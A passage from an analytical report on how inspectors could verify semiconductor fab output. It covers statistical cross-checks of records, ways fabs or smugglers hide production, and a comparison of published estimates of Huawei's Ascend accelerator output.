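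However, they reconstructed only one week out of 52 years, at a civilian reactor whose owner was helping them, and nobody had planted a false record for them to find. Reistad and colleagues expect inspectors who seriously doubt the records to go back to physical samples. They also note that a state could claim to have lost its records. Such a claim can be hard to disprove, because people discard records for ordinary reasons. The surviving JEEP II paper rolls, for example, sat on shelves with a label marking them for disposal after five years.

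A fab has pairs of records that can be checked against each other. If a scanner's log shows that it stopped for three days, its light source should have fired very few pulses in those days, and a separate electricity meter should show lower use. Comparing when events happened is a stricter test than comparing yearly totals, since a forger can correct a total by changing one number.

### Testing a declared wafer total

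When only totals survive, an inspector can compare each one with the declaration. If D is the declared number of wafers, x the estimate from one source and s its standard error, the distance between them in standard deviations is

z = (x − D) ÷ s

If the declaration is true and the error well estimated, z will lie between −2 and 2 about 95 percent of the time.

Suppose a fab declares that it made 100,000 wafers of 7-nanometer chips in a year, and an inspector has four sources to check this against. The estimates in the table are invented. The errors for electricity and photoresist come from the earlier sections, and the photoresist error assumes that the fab's recipes survived. The other two errors are assumptions.

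| Source | Estimated wafers | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | 95,000 | 23,000 | −0.2 |
| Photoresist purchases | 104,000 | 11,000 | 0.4 |
| Bills for laser pulses | 96,000 | 8,000 | −0.5 |
| Blank wafer purchases, minus tests and scrap | 125,000 | 5,000 | 5.0 |

The standard way to combine such estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of its standard error:

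combined estimate = (x₁/s₁² + x₂/s₂² + …) ÷ (1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

combined error = 1 ÷ √(1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …)

The combined estimate from all four sources is 114,600 wafers with an error of 3,900. That is 3.7 standard deviations above the declared number, so the inspector has good reason to doubt the declaration. But 114,600 is a poor estimate of the true number, because it combines sources that contradict each other. Without the blank wafers, the combined estimate is 98,500 with an error of 6,200, which fits the declaration well.

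Before using the average, the inspector should check whether the sources agree with each other. One way is to calculate how many standard deviations each source is from the average, square those numbers and add them up. If four sources differed only by chance, the total would be about 3 on average. The total for these four is 11.4, and chance alone would produce a total that high only about once in a hundred times.

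Physicists also have to reconcile sources that disagree. In *Fitting and Analysis Technique for Inconsistent Nuclear Data*, Schnabel (2018) explains that when measurements contain unrecognized systematic errors, standard fitting gives doubtful results with error estimates that are too small. Schnabel proposes a method that detects the inconsistency and finds subsets of the data that agree. This is sensible for honest measurements, but if a forger has adjusted several records to match, the subset that agrees may be the forged one.

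A fab could hide wafers by editing its recipes to overstate how many exposures each wafer gets. Suppose it made 125,000 wafers with 80 exposures each, which is 10 million exposures. If the edited recipes showed 100 exposures per wafer, the same 10 million would imply only 100,000 wafers. Genuine records of photoresist purchases, pulse bills and electricity use could all support this false total, because the inspector would use the same false exposure count to convert each of them into wafers. An estimate based on blank wafers would be unaffected, since each finished wafer starts as one blank however many exposures it gets.

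The inspector could test this explanation against the photomasks. A product with 100 exposures generally needs about 100 masks, so a mask shop's record of an order for only 80 would contradict the edited recipes. The fab might instead claim that it used the extra 25,000 blank wafers for tests. The inspector could then ask to see those wafers, or receipts from whoever took them away.

### The smallest diversion that would stand out

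An inspector who investigates whenever an estimate is more than 1.64 standard errors above the declaration will wrongly suspect an honest fab 5 percent of the time. Hidden production must be about 3.3 times the standard error for the estimate to have a 95 percent chance of exceeding that threshold. The table applies this to the imaginary fab.

| Evidence | Standard error | Smallest diversion likely to stand out |
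|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | 23% | 76,000 wafers |
| Photoresist purchases | 11% | 36,000 wafers |
| Bills for laser pulses | 8% | 26,000 wafers |
| Blank wafer purchases | 5% | 16,000 wafers |
| All four, if independent | 3.9% | 13,000 wafers |

At the yields used earlier for Huawei's Ascend 910C, 13,000 wafers would make about 110,000 accelerators, with the computing power of roughly 90,000 H100s. That is near the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten thought a determined government could hide.

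The threshold is also loose enough that inspectors who checked 20 honest fabs every year would wrongly suspect one a year on average. That error rate may be acceptable for deciding when to ask questions, but a public accusation would need stronger evidence. A threshold of three standard deviations would increase the smallest diversion likely to stand out from 13,000 to 18,000 wafers.

Shared assumptions make these figures too optimistic. If n sources have the same standard error s and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average is

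s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

Averaging four independent sources, each with an error of 10 percent, gives an error of 5 percent. If half of each source's variance comes from the same assumption, such as the number of exposures per wafer, the correlation between sources (ρ) is 0.5 and the error of the average is 7.9 percent, the same as for 1.6 independent sources. Adding more sources that share the assumption would never bring the error below 7.1 percent, so adding a second source that doesn't use it to the first reduces the error more than adding ten that do.

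### Three ways to deceive an inspector

A fab can misstate how much it made, or it can report the right amount but lie about which chips the wafers carried or who bought them. Its government can also keep an entire production line off the books. Each of these deceptions leaves a different set of records that still agree with each other.

| Deception | Records that would still agree | Comparisons that could expose it |
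|---|---|---|
| Altered totals | Records the fab controls | Supplier and vendor records against the declared output |
| True totals, false product or customer | Wafer, chemical, electricity and pulse totals | Photomasks, wafer maps, memory deliveries and the named customer's records |
| Undeclared line with its own supplies | Everything at the declared fab | Suppliers' total sales against the sum of declared fabs, and chips found elsewhere |

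### Altered totals and the inquiry at Samsung

A fab could hide some of its output by reporting its wafer count accurately but understating its yield. In the earlier example, 10,000 wafers with a 30 percent yield gave 228,000 good Ascend dies. Claiming a 20 percent yield would hide 76,000 of them, enough for 38,000 packages, and the wafer counts would still agree in every comparison. To catch this, an inspector would need to compare the claimed yield with the wafer maps, the scrapped dies, or the roughly 300,000 HBM stacks that the hidden packages would require.

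Reports from South Korea in February 2022 suggest how a false yield might come to light. *Fraud at Samsung's chip division under investigation after huge order loss* (Farooqui, 2022) describes an inquiry into whether current and former executives at Samsung's foundry, which makes chips for other companies, had falsified yields for its 5- and 4-nanometer processes. Samsung also reportedly wanted to know what had happened to money meant for improving yields. The yield of one 4-nanometer chip made for Qualcomm was reportedly just 35 percent.

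Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* quotes an unnamed Samsung official who said the foundry was struggling to deliver enough chips to fill its orders. This shortfall apparently first raised doubts about the yields it had reported. The comparison is a simple material balance, because if the wafer count is right and the reported yield is too high, the customer receives fewer good chips than expected. TechPowerUp's *Samsung Employees Being Investigated for "Fabricating" Yields* (2022) notes that customers' wafer orders and prices depend on the yield, so an error affects other companies quickly.

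The reports don't establish that anyone falsified anything. Samsung told the Korean outlet that it carried out such reviews regularly. *Samsung Electronics "Foundry Yield Stabilization... Confident in Memory Superiority"*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that a vice president told investors in April that the early improvement in 4-nanometer yields had been somewhat delayed but was now on the expected path. SemiAnalysis repeated allegations that the foundry had misled customers and even Samsung's chairman, but those allegations also came from Korean media.

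Even if the allegations were true, this falsification would be easier to catch than the kind an arms inspector would be looking for. The foundry's managers allegedly overstated the yield, so customers had a reason to complain about missing chips. A fab hiding accelerators would understate the yield, leaving surplus chips that no customer was expecting.

### True totals under a false name

Suppose a fab makes 10,000 wafers of Ascend dies but records them as phone processors. Its purchases of blank wafers, photoresist and electricity might all look normal. But 10,000 wafers of phone processors, at 439 candidate dies each and a 70 percent yield, should produce about 3 million working chips, and these wouldn't appear in the stock or sales of the phone company named in the records. As in North Korea, there would be mismatches on both sides, because the hidden Ascend dies would also need about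 900,000 HBM stacks that the declared products couldn't explain.

A false customer name is harder to catch when the chips are real, because the masks, wafer maps and memory deliveries are all correct. Huawei appears to have obtained TSMC dies this way, through the company Sophgo. The best check is to ask the named buyer to show the chips, though smugglers of finished servers have tried to defeat it.

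CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site. It found that when smugglers learned of an upcoming inspection, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached the copies to other servers for the inspectors to see.

A criminal case in New York involves a larger operation. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* (March 2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed to be their end user. Many of the servers allegedly went on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. Before a later inspection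 by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded two men who allegedly used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and put them on the replicas.

One of the accused, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges. In a separate case, US Department of Justice prosecutors allege that three people used the names of companies in Thailand as the supposed buyers of servers meant for China.

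So a list of serial numbers can match every sticker in a warehouse while the chips are in another country. Both deceptions worked because the number on a box doesn't show which chips are inside. Inspectors could largely solve this problem by choosing servers at random, switching them on and reading the identifier in each chip. Unannounced visits would also help, because the preparations prosecutors described took time.

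### An undeclared line with its own supplies

If a government runs a secret fab with separate deliveries, staff and power, every record at its declared fabs can be true, and the test with four sources would show nothing wrong. To detect the secret fab, an inspector would have to compare each supplier's total sales with the total that all declared fabs received from it.

The hidden line may be small compared with those totals. If a country's declared fabs used 5 million blank wafers a year, a hidden line that used 50,000 would add only 1 percent. By the 3.3 rule, the inspector would need to keep the combined error from both sides of the balance to 0.3 percent. Specialized supplies are easier to balance because there are fewer of them. For example, the hidden line would also need several advanced scanners, which a vendor can list individually.

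If the government also made its own scanners and materials in secret, no supplier's accounts would reveal the production line. The inspector would then have to find the building, a chip made there or someone who had worked there. North Korea's bulky waste gave inspectors a physical target even after other evidence failed. A fab's closest equivalents are its power supply and cooling equipment, but other kinds of factories have these too.

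### How many people would have to keep quiet?

The three deceptions need different numbers of accomplices. A few engineers could edit the recipes in the worked example, but to make the blank wafer records match, they would need help from every company that sold wafers to the fab. Recording AI dies as phone processors requires cooperation from mask makers, test engineers, a packaging plant and the supposed customer. Many line workers wouldn't need to know, because they handle wafer lots in closed containers under whatever product name the system displays. Keeping a fab secret requires silence from its entire staff and from the people who built and supply it.

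A simple model shows how the number of people who know a secret affects the chance of keeping it. Suppose each person has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year. Over five years, 20 people would have a 37 percent chance of keeping the secret, and 200 people would have almost none. If the yearly chance were 0.1 percent, those figures would rise to 90 percent for 20 people and 37 percent for 200. Careful selection and fear can therefore offset a tenfold increase in accomplices if they make each person a tenth as likely to reveal the secret.

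Baker and colleagues assess three ways to obtain such information. Their report is about developing and using AI models, but the methods also apply to fabs.

Whistleblower programs would confidentially show employees some of what their employer had declared. A lithography technician who saw a declared total of 100,000 wafers might know that the line had run too fast for the total to be that low. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence employees, and anonymous reporting or financial rewards could encourage them to speak.

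Interviews can work even when employees want to protect the secret, because people who have agreed on a false story may struggle to tell it consistently. An inspector could ask workers from different shifts when a machine was down and compare their answers with the logs. Limiting the questions to an agreed list would help protect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse the technology.

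National intelligence agencies can search for evidence without the other side's cooperation, but their findings are harder for other countries to check, and an agency may not want to reveal how it obtained them. One reason North Korea gave for refusing inspections was that the IAEA had relied on satellite evidence from a third party.

Baker and colleagues consider all three methods relatively simple and well established, so governments could use them at short notice. But they say it is unclear how effective the methods are, and they warn that automation could reduce the number of people able to reveal a violation. They assess financial audits similarly, noting that accounts can be forged but that forging them is riskier when an accountant might report it.

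Separate ownership of the sources matters, as well as the number of people involved. If one government controls the fab, the mask shop, the utility and the memory maker, it could order all their records altered to match. An inspector would then learn more from one foreign supplier's invoices than from a dozen matching domestic files.

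## How well have outsiders reconstructed Huawei's AI chip output?

Attempts to estimate Huawei's AI chip output are the nearest thing to a real test of these methods. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI accelerators, says little about how many Ascend accelerators it makes, so analysts have estimated the number from foreign suppliers' sales, scanner counts and the chips themselves. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up with demand. *Глава Huawei* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews, then reported that Huawei's Eric Xu had said Ascend outsold Nvidia in China. Neither report gives a unit count.

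Outsiders cannot check their estimates against Huawei's own production figure, which is a large gap in the test, since the operator's plutonium figure was available for comparison at Trawsfynydd. They can only compare the estimates with each other, with chips that laboratories have taken apart, and with later evidence.

Most estimates up to 2025 concern the Ascend 910B, which has one logic die and four HBM stacks, and the 910C, which has two of the same dies and eight stacks.

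### The wafers TSMC made for Sophgo

American export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, when the two companies were planning to produce a 7-nanometer AI chip. TSMC later made millions of dies for Huawei's Ascend chips anyway, because the orders came from Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer. As in the false-customer deception described earlier, the wafers were real and TSMC presumably counted them accurately, but it would have recorded none of these dies as Huawei's.

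The deception came to light in October 2024, when the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart at least one Huawei accelerator and found a 910B die made by TSMC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). According to CSIS, an unnamed Taiwanese official later acknowledged to the *New York Times* that the chips had reached Huawei. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

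SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts the purchases at about $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers. That figure is uncertain because SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, who gave a similar one in ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, had not been able to confirm it personally.

The highest estimates of the number of dies are almost 50% above the lowest. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million. Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million, and a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) gives nearly 3 million. The analyst Lennart Heim also estimated about 3 million, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

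Differences in assumed yield could explain the whole gap. If TSMC charged $10,000 per wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, or 3.8 million dies at 76 candidate dies per wafer. A yield of 55 percent, the earlier estimate for a die this size on TSMC's process in 2019, would give 2.1 million good dies. A yield of 76 percent, which is believable after several more years of improvement in the process, would give 2.9 million. TSMC's wafer maps would show the actual yield.

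The US government investigated TSMC, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. In January 2025 the Commerce Department had introduced the Foundry Rule, which lets only companies on an approved list order advanced chips freely. CSIS warns that a company on the list might still be tempted to order chips for Huawei. Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still getting network chips and data center processors from TSMC through shell companies, though they published no proof.

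TSMC might have caught the deception by checking its own files. It had prepared to make an AI chip for Huawei before the 2020 ban, so it could have compared that design with the photomasks for Sophgo's large die.

### What the teardowns corrected

Six days after the first teardown became public, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) still described Huawei's supply from TSMC as relatively small. According to the article, Huawei relied mainly on SMIC, which had processed tens of thousands of wafers of the main Ascend die.

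By April 2025 their firm had reversed that judgment. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* states that TSMC made the dies in the vast majority of 910Bs and 910Cs, including every one that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained. SMIC's 7-nanometer process spaces circuit features differently from TSMC's, so close examination of a die should show which company made it, even if the paperwork is wrong.

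TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had completed its first analysis of a 910C. In October it reported that several samples contained TSMC dies and older memory from Samsung and SK hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). Notebookcheck reports that TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analyzed in 2024, not a newer product.

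The teardowns prove that TSMC's dies reached Huawei, but they reveal less about SMIC's share. If five randomly chosen accelerators all contained TSMC dies, SMIC's share could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence, by the sampling formula used earlier for unregistered chips. The public accounts don't give the number of accelerators examined, and the samples were not random, because laboratories tested what they could get, which may have been older stock.

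SMIC's contribution is hard to estimate from Huawei's shipments because TSMC's dies could account for all of them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which have two dies each. If all the 2024 units were 910Bs, the two years' shipments contained about 2 million dies. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have used about 2.5 million dies, fewer than TSMC's 2.9 million.

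Yet Patel and colleagues also expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. If all these figures are right, Huawei entered 2026 with nearly 3 million unused dies, enough for more than a million 910Cs. A teardown can't reveal dies still in storage. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025), a former White House official's testimony to Congress, was much more cautious about SMIC, saying in November 2025 only that China was "likely producing some 7nm AI chips domestically".

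### A forecast from SMIC's scanners

One early forecast is specific enough to check. In September 2023 Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated SMIC's future 7-nanometer output from its scanners. They had heard that its first 7-nanometer fab would have 15 advanced immersion scanners by mid-2024. They assumed that each could make 165 exposures an hour, half of ASML's rating, and that each wafer needed 60 exposures on these machines. Over a 720-hour month,

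15 × 165 × 720 ÷ 60 = 29,700 wafers

which matches their forecast of 30,000. They expected SMIC to need a few quarters after mid-2024 to reach full production.

CSIS reported in early 2025 that SMIC was making 20,000 such wafers a month, so the forecast was 50 percent too high for that date. CSIS attributes the error to SMIC's shortage of American machines for etching, deposition and inspection. SMIC already had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month across its two advanced facilities, so a count of scanners alone gave a ceiling well above actual output.

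The 2023 forecast was probably too optimistic about yield as well. Patel, Ahmad and Xie had heard that SMIC's defect density was about 0.14 per square centimeter. Under the Poisson model described earlier, that means a yield of 39 percent for the 910's 665-square-millimeter die. CSIS's sources put the real figure at 20 percent. Together, the errors in wafers and yield would have made the forecast of good Ascend dies almost three times too high if SMIC had made only Ascend dies.

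The 20 percent figure conflicts with the *Financial Times* report of nearly 40 percent. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked with reduced performance.

The forecast was more accurate about technology. It predicted a 5-nanometer-class chip from SMIC in 2025 or 2026. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) confirms that SMIC has made a phone processor on its N+3 process, although Epoch AI puts the density at 113 million transistors per square millimeter, below the 130 million forecast. TechInsights doubts that N+3 can produce large AI dies at a useful yield, while Epoch AI says Huawei's new Ascend 950 uses it. A teardown of a 950 could show whether the chip was made on N+3, but it couldn't show the yield.

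SMIC's capacity then grew partly through machines that vendors had sold to other fabs. Sources told CSIS that two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei fab in Dongguan had legally bought American equipment, and that Huawei arranged its transfer to SMIC's Shanghai plant by early 2025. The vendors' installation files could still have listed the original buyers' addresses.

### The memory left in stock

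Memory became the tighter limit once SMIC could make enough dies. News of an American ban on HBM sales leaked in August 2024, but the ban took effect only in December, which gave Chinese companies months to stock up. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million foreign stacks.

Epoch AI started from the 13 million to estimate how many stacks Huawei still had at the start of 2026. It assumes that 80 percent went to Huawei, or 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory in 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025, at a packaging yield of 80 percent:

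10.4 million − (300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 2.8 million stacks

At the same yield, these are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The result is sensitive to errors in its inputs because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the original stock was 10 percent larger or smaller, the remainder changes by 37 percent. An error in the number of 910Cs that Huawei had already made also matters, since an extra 100,000 would have used up 1 million of the 2.8 million stacks.

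Smuggled memory adds another uncertain amount to the estimate. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that allegedly helped supply restricted memory to China. It treated revenue above the usual level as smuggled HBM and converted it to gigabytes at $15 each. This adds about 150,000 910Cs to the 2026 estimate, but Epoch AI calls the method highly speculative. Revenue might rise for an innocent reason, and smugglers could use companies that don't publish their revenue.

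Estimates of how many accelerators China can make with its own HBM depend heavily on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI uses a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 only at the end of the year, and that each wafer takes five months to become part of a finished accelerator. Without these two assumptions, its estimate of 2026 output from Chinese HBM would be nearly a million accelerators instead of 240,000.

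### The estimates side by side

US officials have given very different figures for Huawei's capacity to make AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year was "at or below" 200,000, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) also reports the 200,000 figure. In December 2025, the House committee's letter cited a report that White House officials expected capacity for the 910C to reach "a few million" in 2026. The committee's chair disputed this estimate, which the officials had used in deciding to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China.

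News outlets have also reported Huawei's own plans. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* summarizes a Bloomberg report that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, double the 2025 number, and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies. Epoch AI cites a later *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units.

| Year | Source and date | Estimate | What it counts | Method |
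|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 507,000 | Accelerators | Model of die and memory supply |
| 2025 | CSIS, early 2025 | 750,000 910Cs, from TSMC dies alone | Accelerators, over an unstated period | Interviews: 2 million dies, 75% packaging yield |
| 2025 | Kessler, June 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | "Chips" (capacity) | Unpublished |
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Accelerators | Model of die and memory supply |
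| 2025 | American Enterprise Institute, April 2026 | 800,000 | Accelerators | Earlier reports |
| 2025 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Accelerators | Production model |
| 2026 | Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | Accelerators | Chinese HBM only |
| 2026 | Huawei's plan, via Bloomberg, 2025 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies | Both | Reported target |
| 2026 | White House officials, December 2025 | "A few million" 910Cs | Accelerators (capacity) | Unpublished |
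| 2026 | Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | Accelerators | Memory supply, source by source |

The three estimates near 800,000 for 2025 are weaker evidence than they look, because the American Enterprise Institute repeats a reported figure and Epoch AI relies on some of the same memory estimates as SemiAnalysis. Bloomberg's report that 600,000 910Cs would be double the 2025 output implies that Huawei made about 300,000 that year, less than half of the 653,000 that Patel and colleagues estimate.

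### Why the estimates disagree

Stored TSMC dies could explain most of the fourfold gap for 2025. Kessler gave no method, but 200,000 is a reasonable figure for accelerators made only with SMIC's dies. At a packaging yield of 75 percent, 200,000 910Cs would need 533,000 good dies. CSIS's figures imply 16 good dies per wafer, so SMIC would have to process 33,000 wafers. That is 14 percent of a year's production at 20,000 wafers a month, a believable share given that SMIC also made phone processors. The TSMC dies would have been enough for another 750,000 to 1.1 million 910Cs.

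Estimates for 2026 disagree mainly because of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The White House figure is plausible only as an estimate of how many dies SMIC could make. CSIS calculated that if SMIC reached its target of 50,000 wafers a month and used them all for Ascends, it would make enough good dies for 400,000 910Cs a month before packaging losses. But at an 80 percent packaging yield, 3 million 910Cs would need about 30 million HBM stacks, more than twice the foreign stock.

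Patel and colleagues' forecast is low because it counts only Chinese HBM. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 accelerators is close to Epoch AI's 240,000 from Chinese HBM partly by coincidence, since the two estimates assume different chips. Patel and colleagues assumed 2 million stacks, with eight in each 910C. Epoch AI assumed that the memory would go into Ascend 950DTs, which use four stacks each, so 2 million stacks could supply up to 500,000 of them.

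The rest of Epoch AI's 1.5 million consists of 430,000 910Cs using foreign memory from before 2026, 80,000 950DTs using newly smuggled HBM, and the 750,000 950PRs mentioned earlier, which need no HBM. In their earlier forecast, Patel and colleagues considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading AI models. Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory, and if Epoch AI is right, that chip made up half of Huawei's 2026 output.

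Confusing dies with accelerators can cause an error almost as large. Huawei's reported target of 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 two-die accelerators, or 600,000 if a quarter of them failed. In the latter case, reading the target as 1.6 million accelerators would put output at about 2.7 times its true level.

The published estimates contain an unresolved conflict. Every accelerator model in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate has two logic dies, so 1.5 million accelerators contain 3 million dies, almost twice Huawei's reported maximum. Stored dies could make up the difference, or Huawei may have raised its target after 2025. Epoch AI assumes that memory limits production, so its method would not reveal a shortage of dies.

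### Which records would have helped most?

The next table shows how much each uncertain input matters. The effects are calculations from the figures above.

| Uncertain input | Published range or assumption | Effect on estimated output | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies from TSMC | 2–2.9 million | 750,000–1.1 million 910Cs | TSMC's wafer maps |
| SMIC's yield on Ascend dies | 20–40% | Twofold | SMIC's wafer maps and test logs |
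| Share of SMIC's 7 nm wafers used for Ascends | Under 10% to 100% | More than tenfold | SMIC's production logs |
| Foreign HBM left for 2026 | 2.8 million stacks | 37% change for a 10% error in the original stock | Memory invoices and packaging plants' stock records |
| Chinese HBM available in 2026 | Timing assumptions | 240,000 to nearly 1 million accelerators | CXMT's delivery records |

Final test logs from the plants that package Ascends would have narrowed the range most. An inspector with complete logs could have counted finished accelerators directly, whether the dies came from TSMC or SMIC and whatever memory Huawei used, instead of estimating output from the five inputs. SMIC's production logs alone would have been much less useful, because Huawei could store the dies for years. A perfect count of SMIC's scanners would hardly have helped, because scanners did not limit production.

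However, Huawei and its Chinese partners control the packaging logs. Among records held outside China, TSMC's wafer maps for the Sophgo orders would be the most valuable, because they could establish how many good dies were behind most of the 2024 and 2025 output. The maps become less useful as Huawei uses up those dies. For 2026, foreign memory invoices would help estimate 910C output but would not cover the 950PR.
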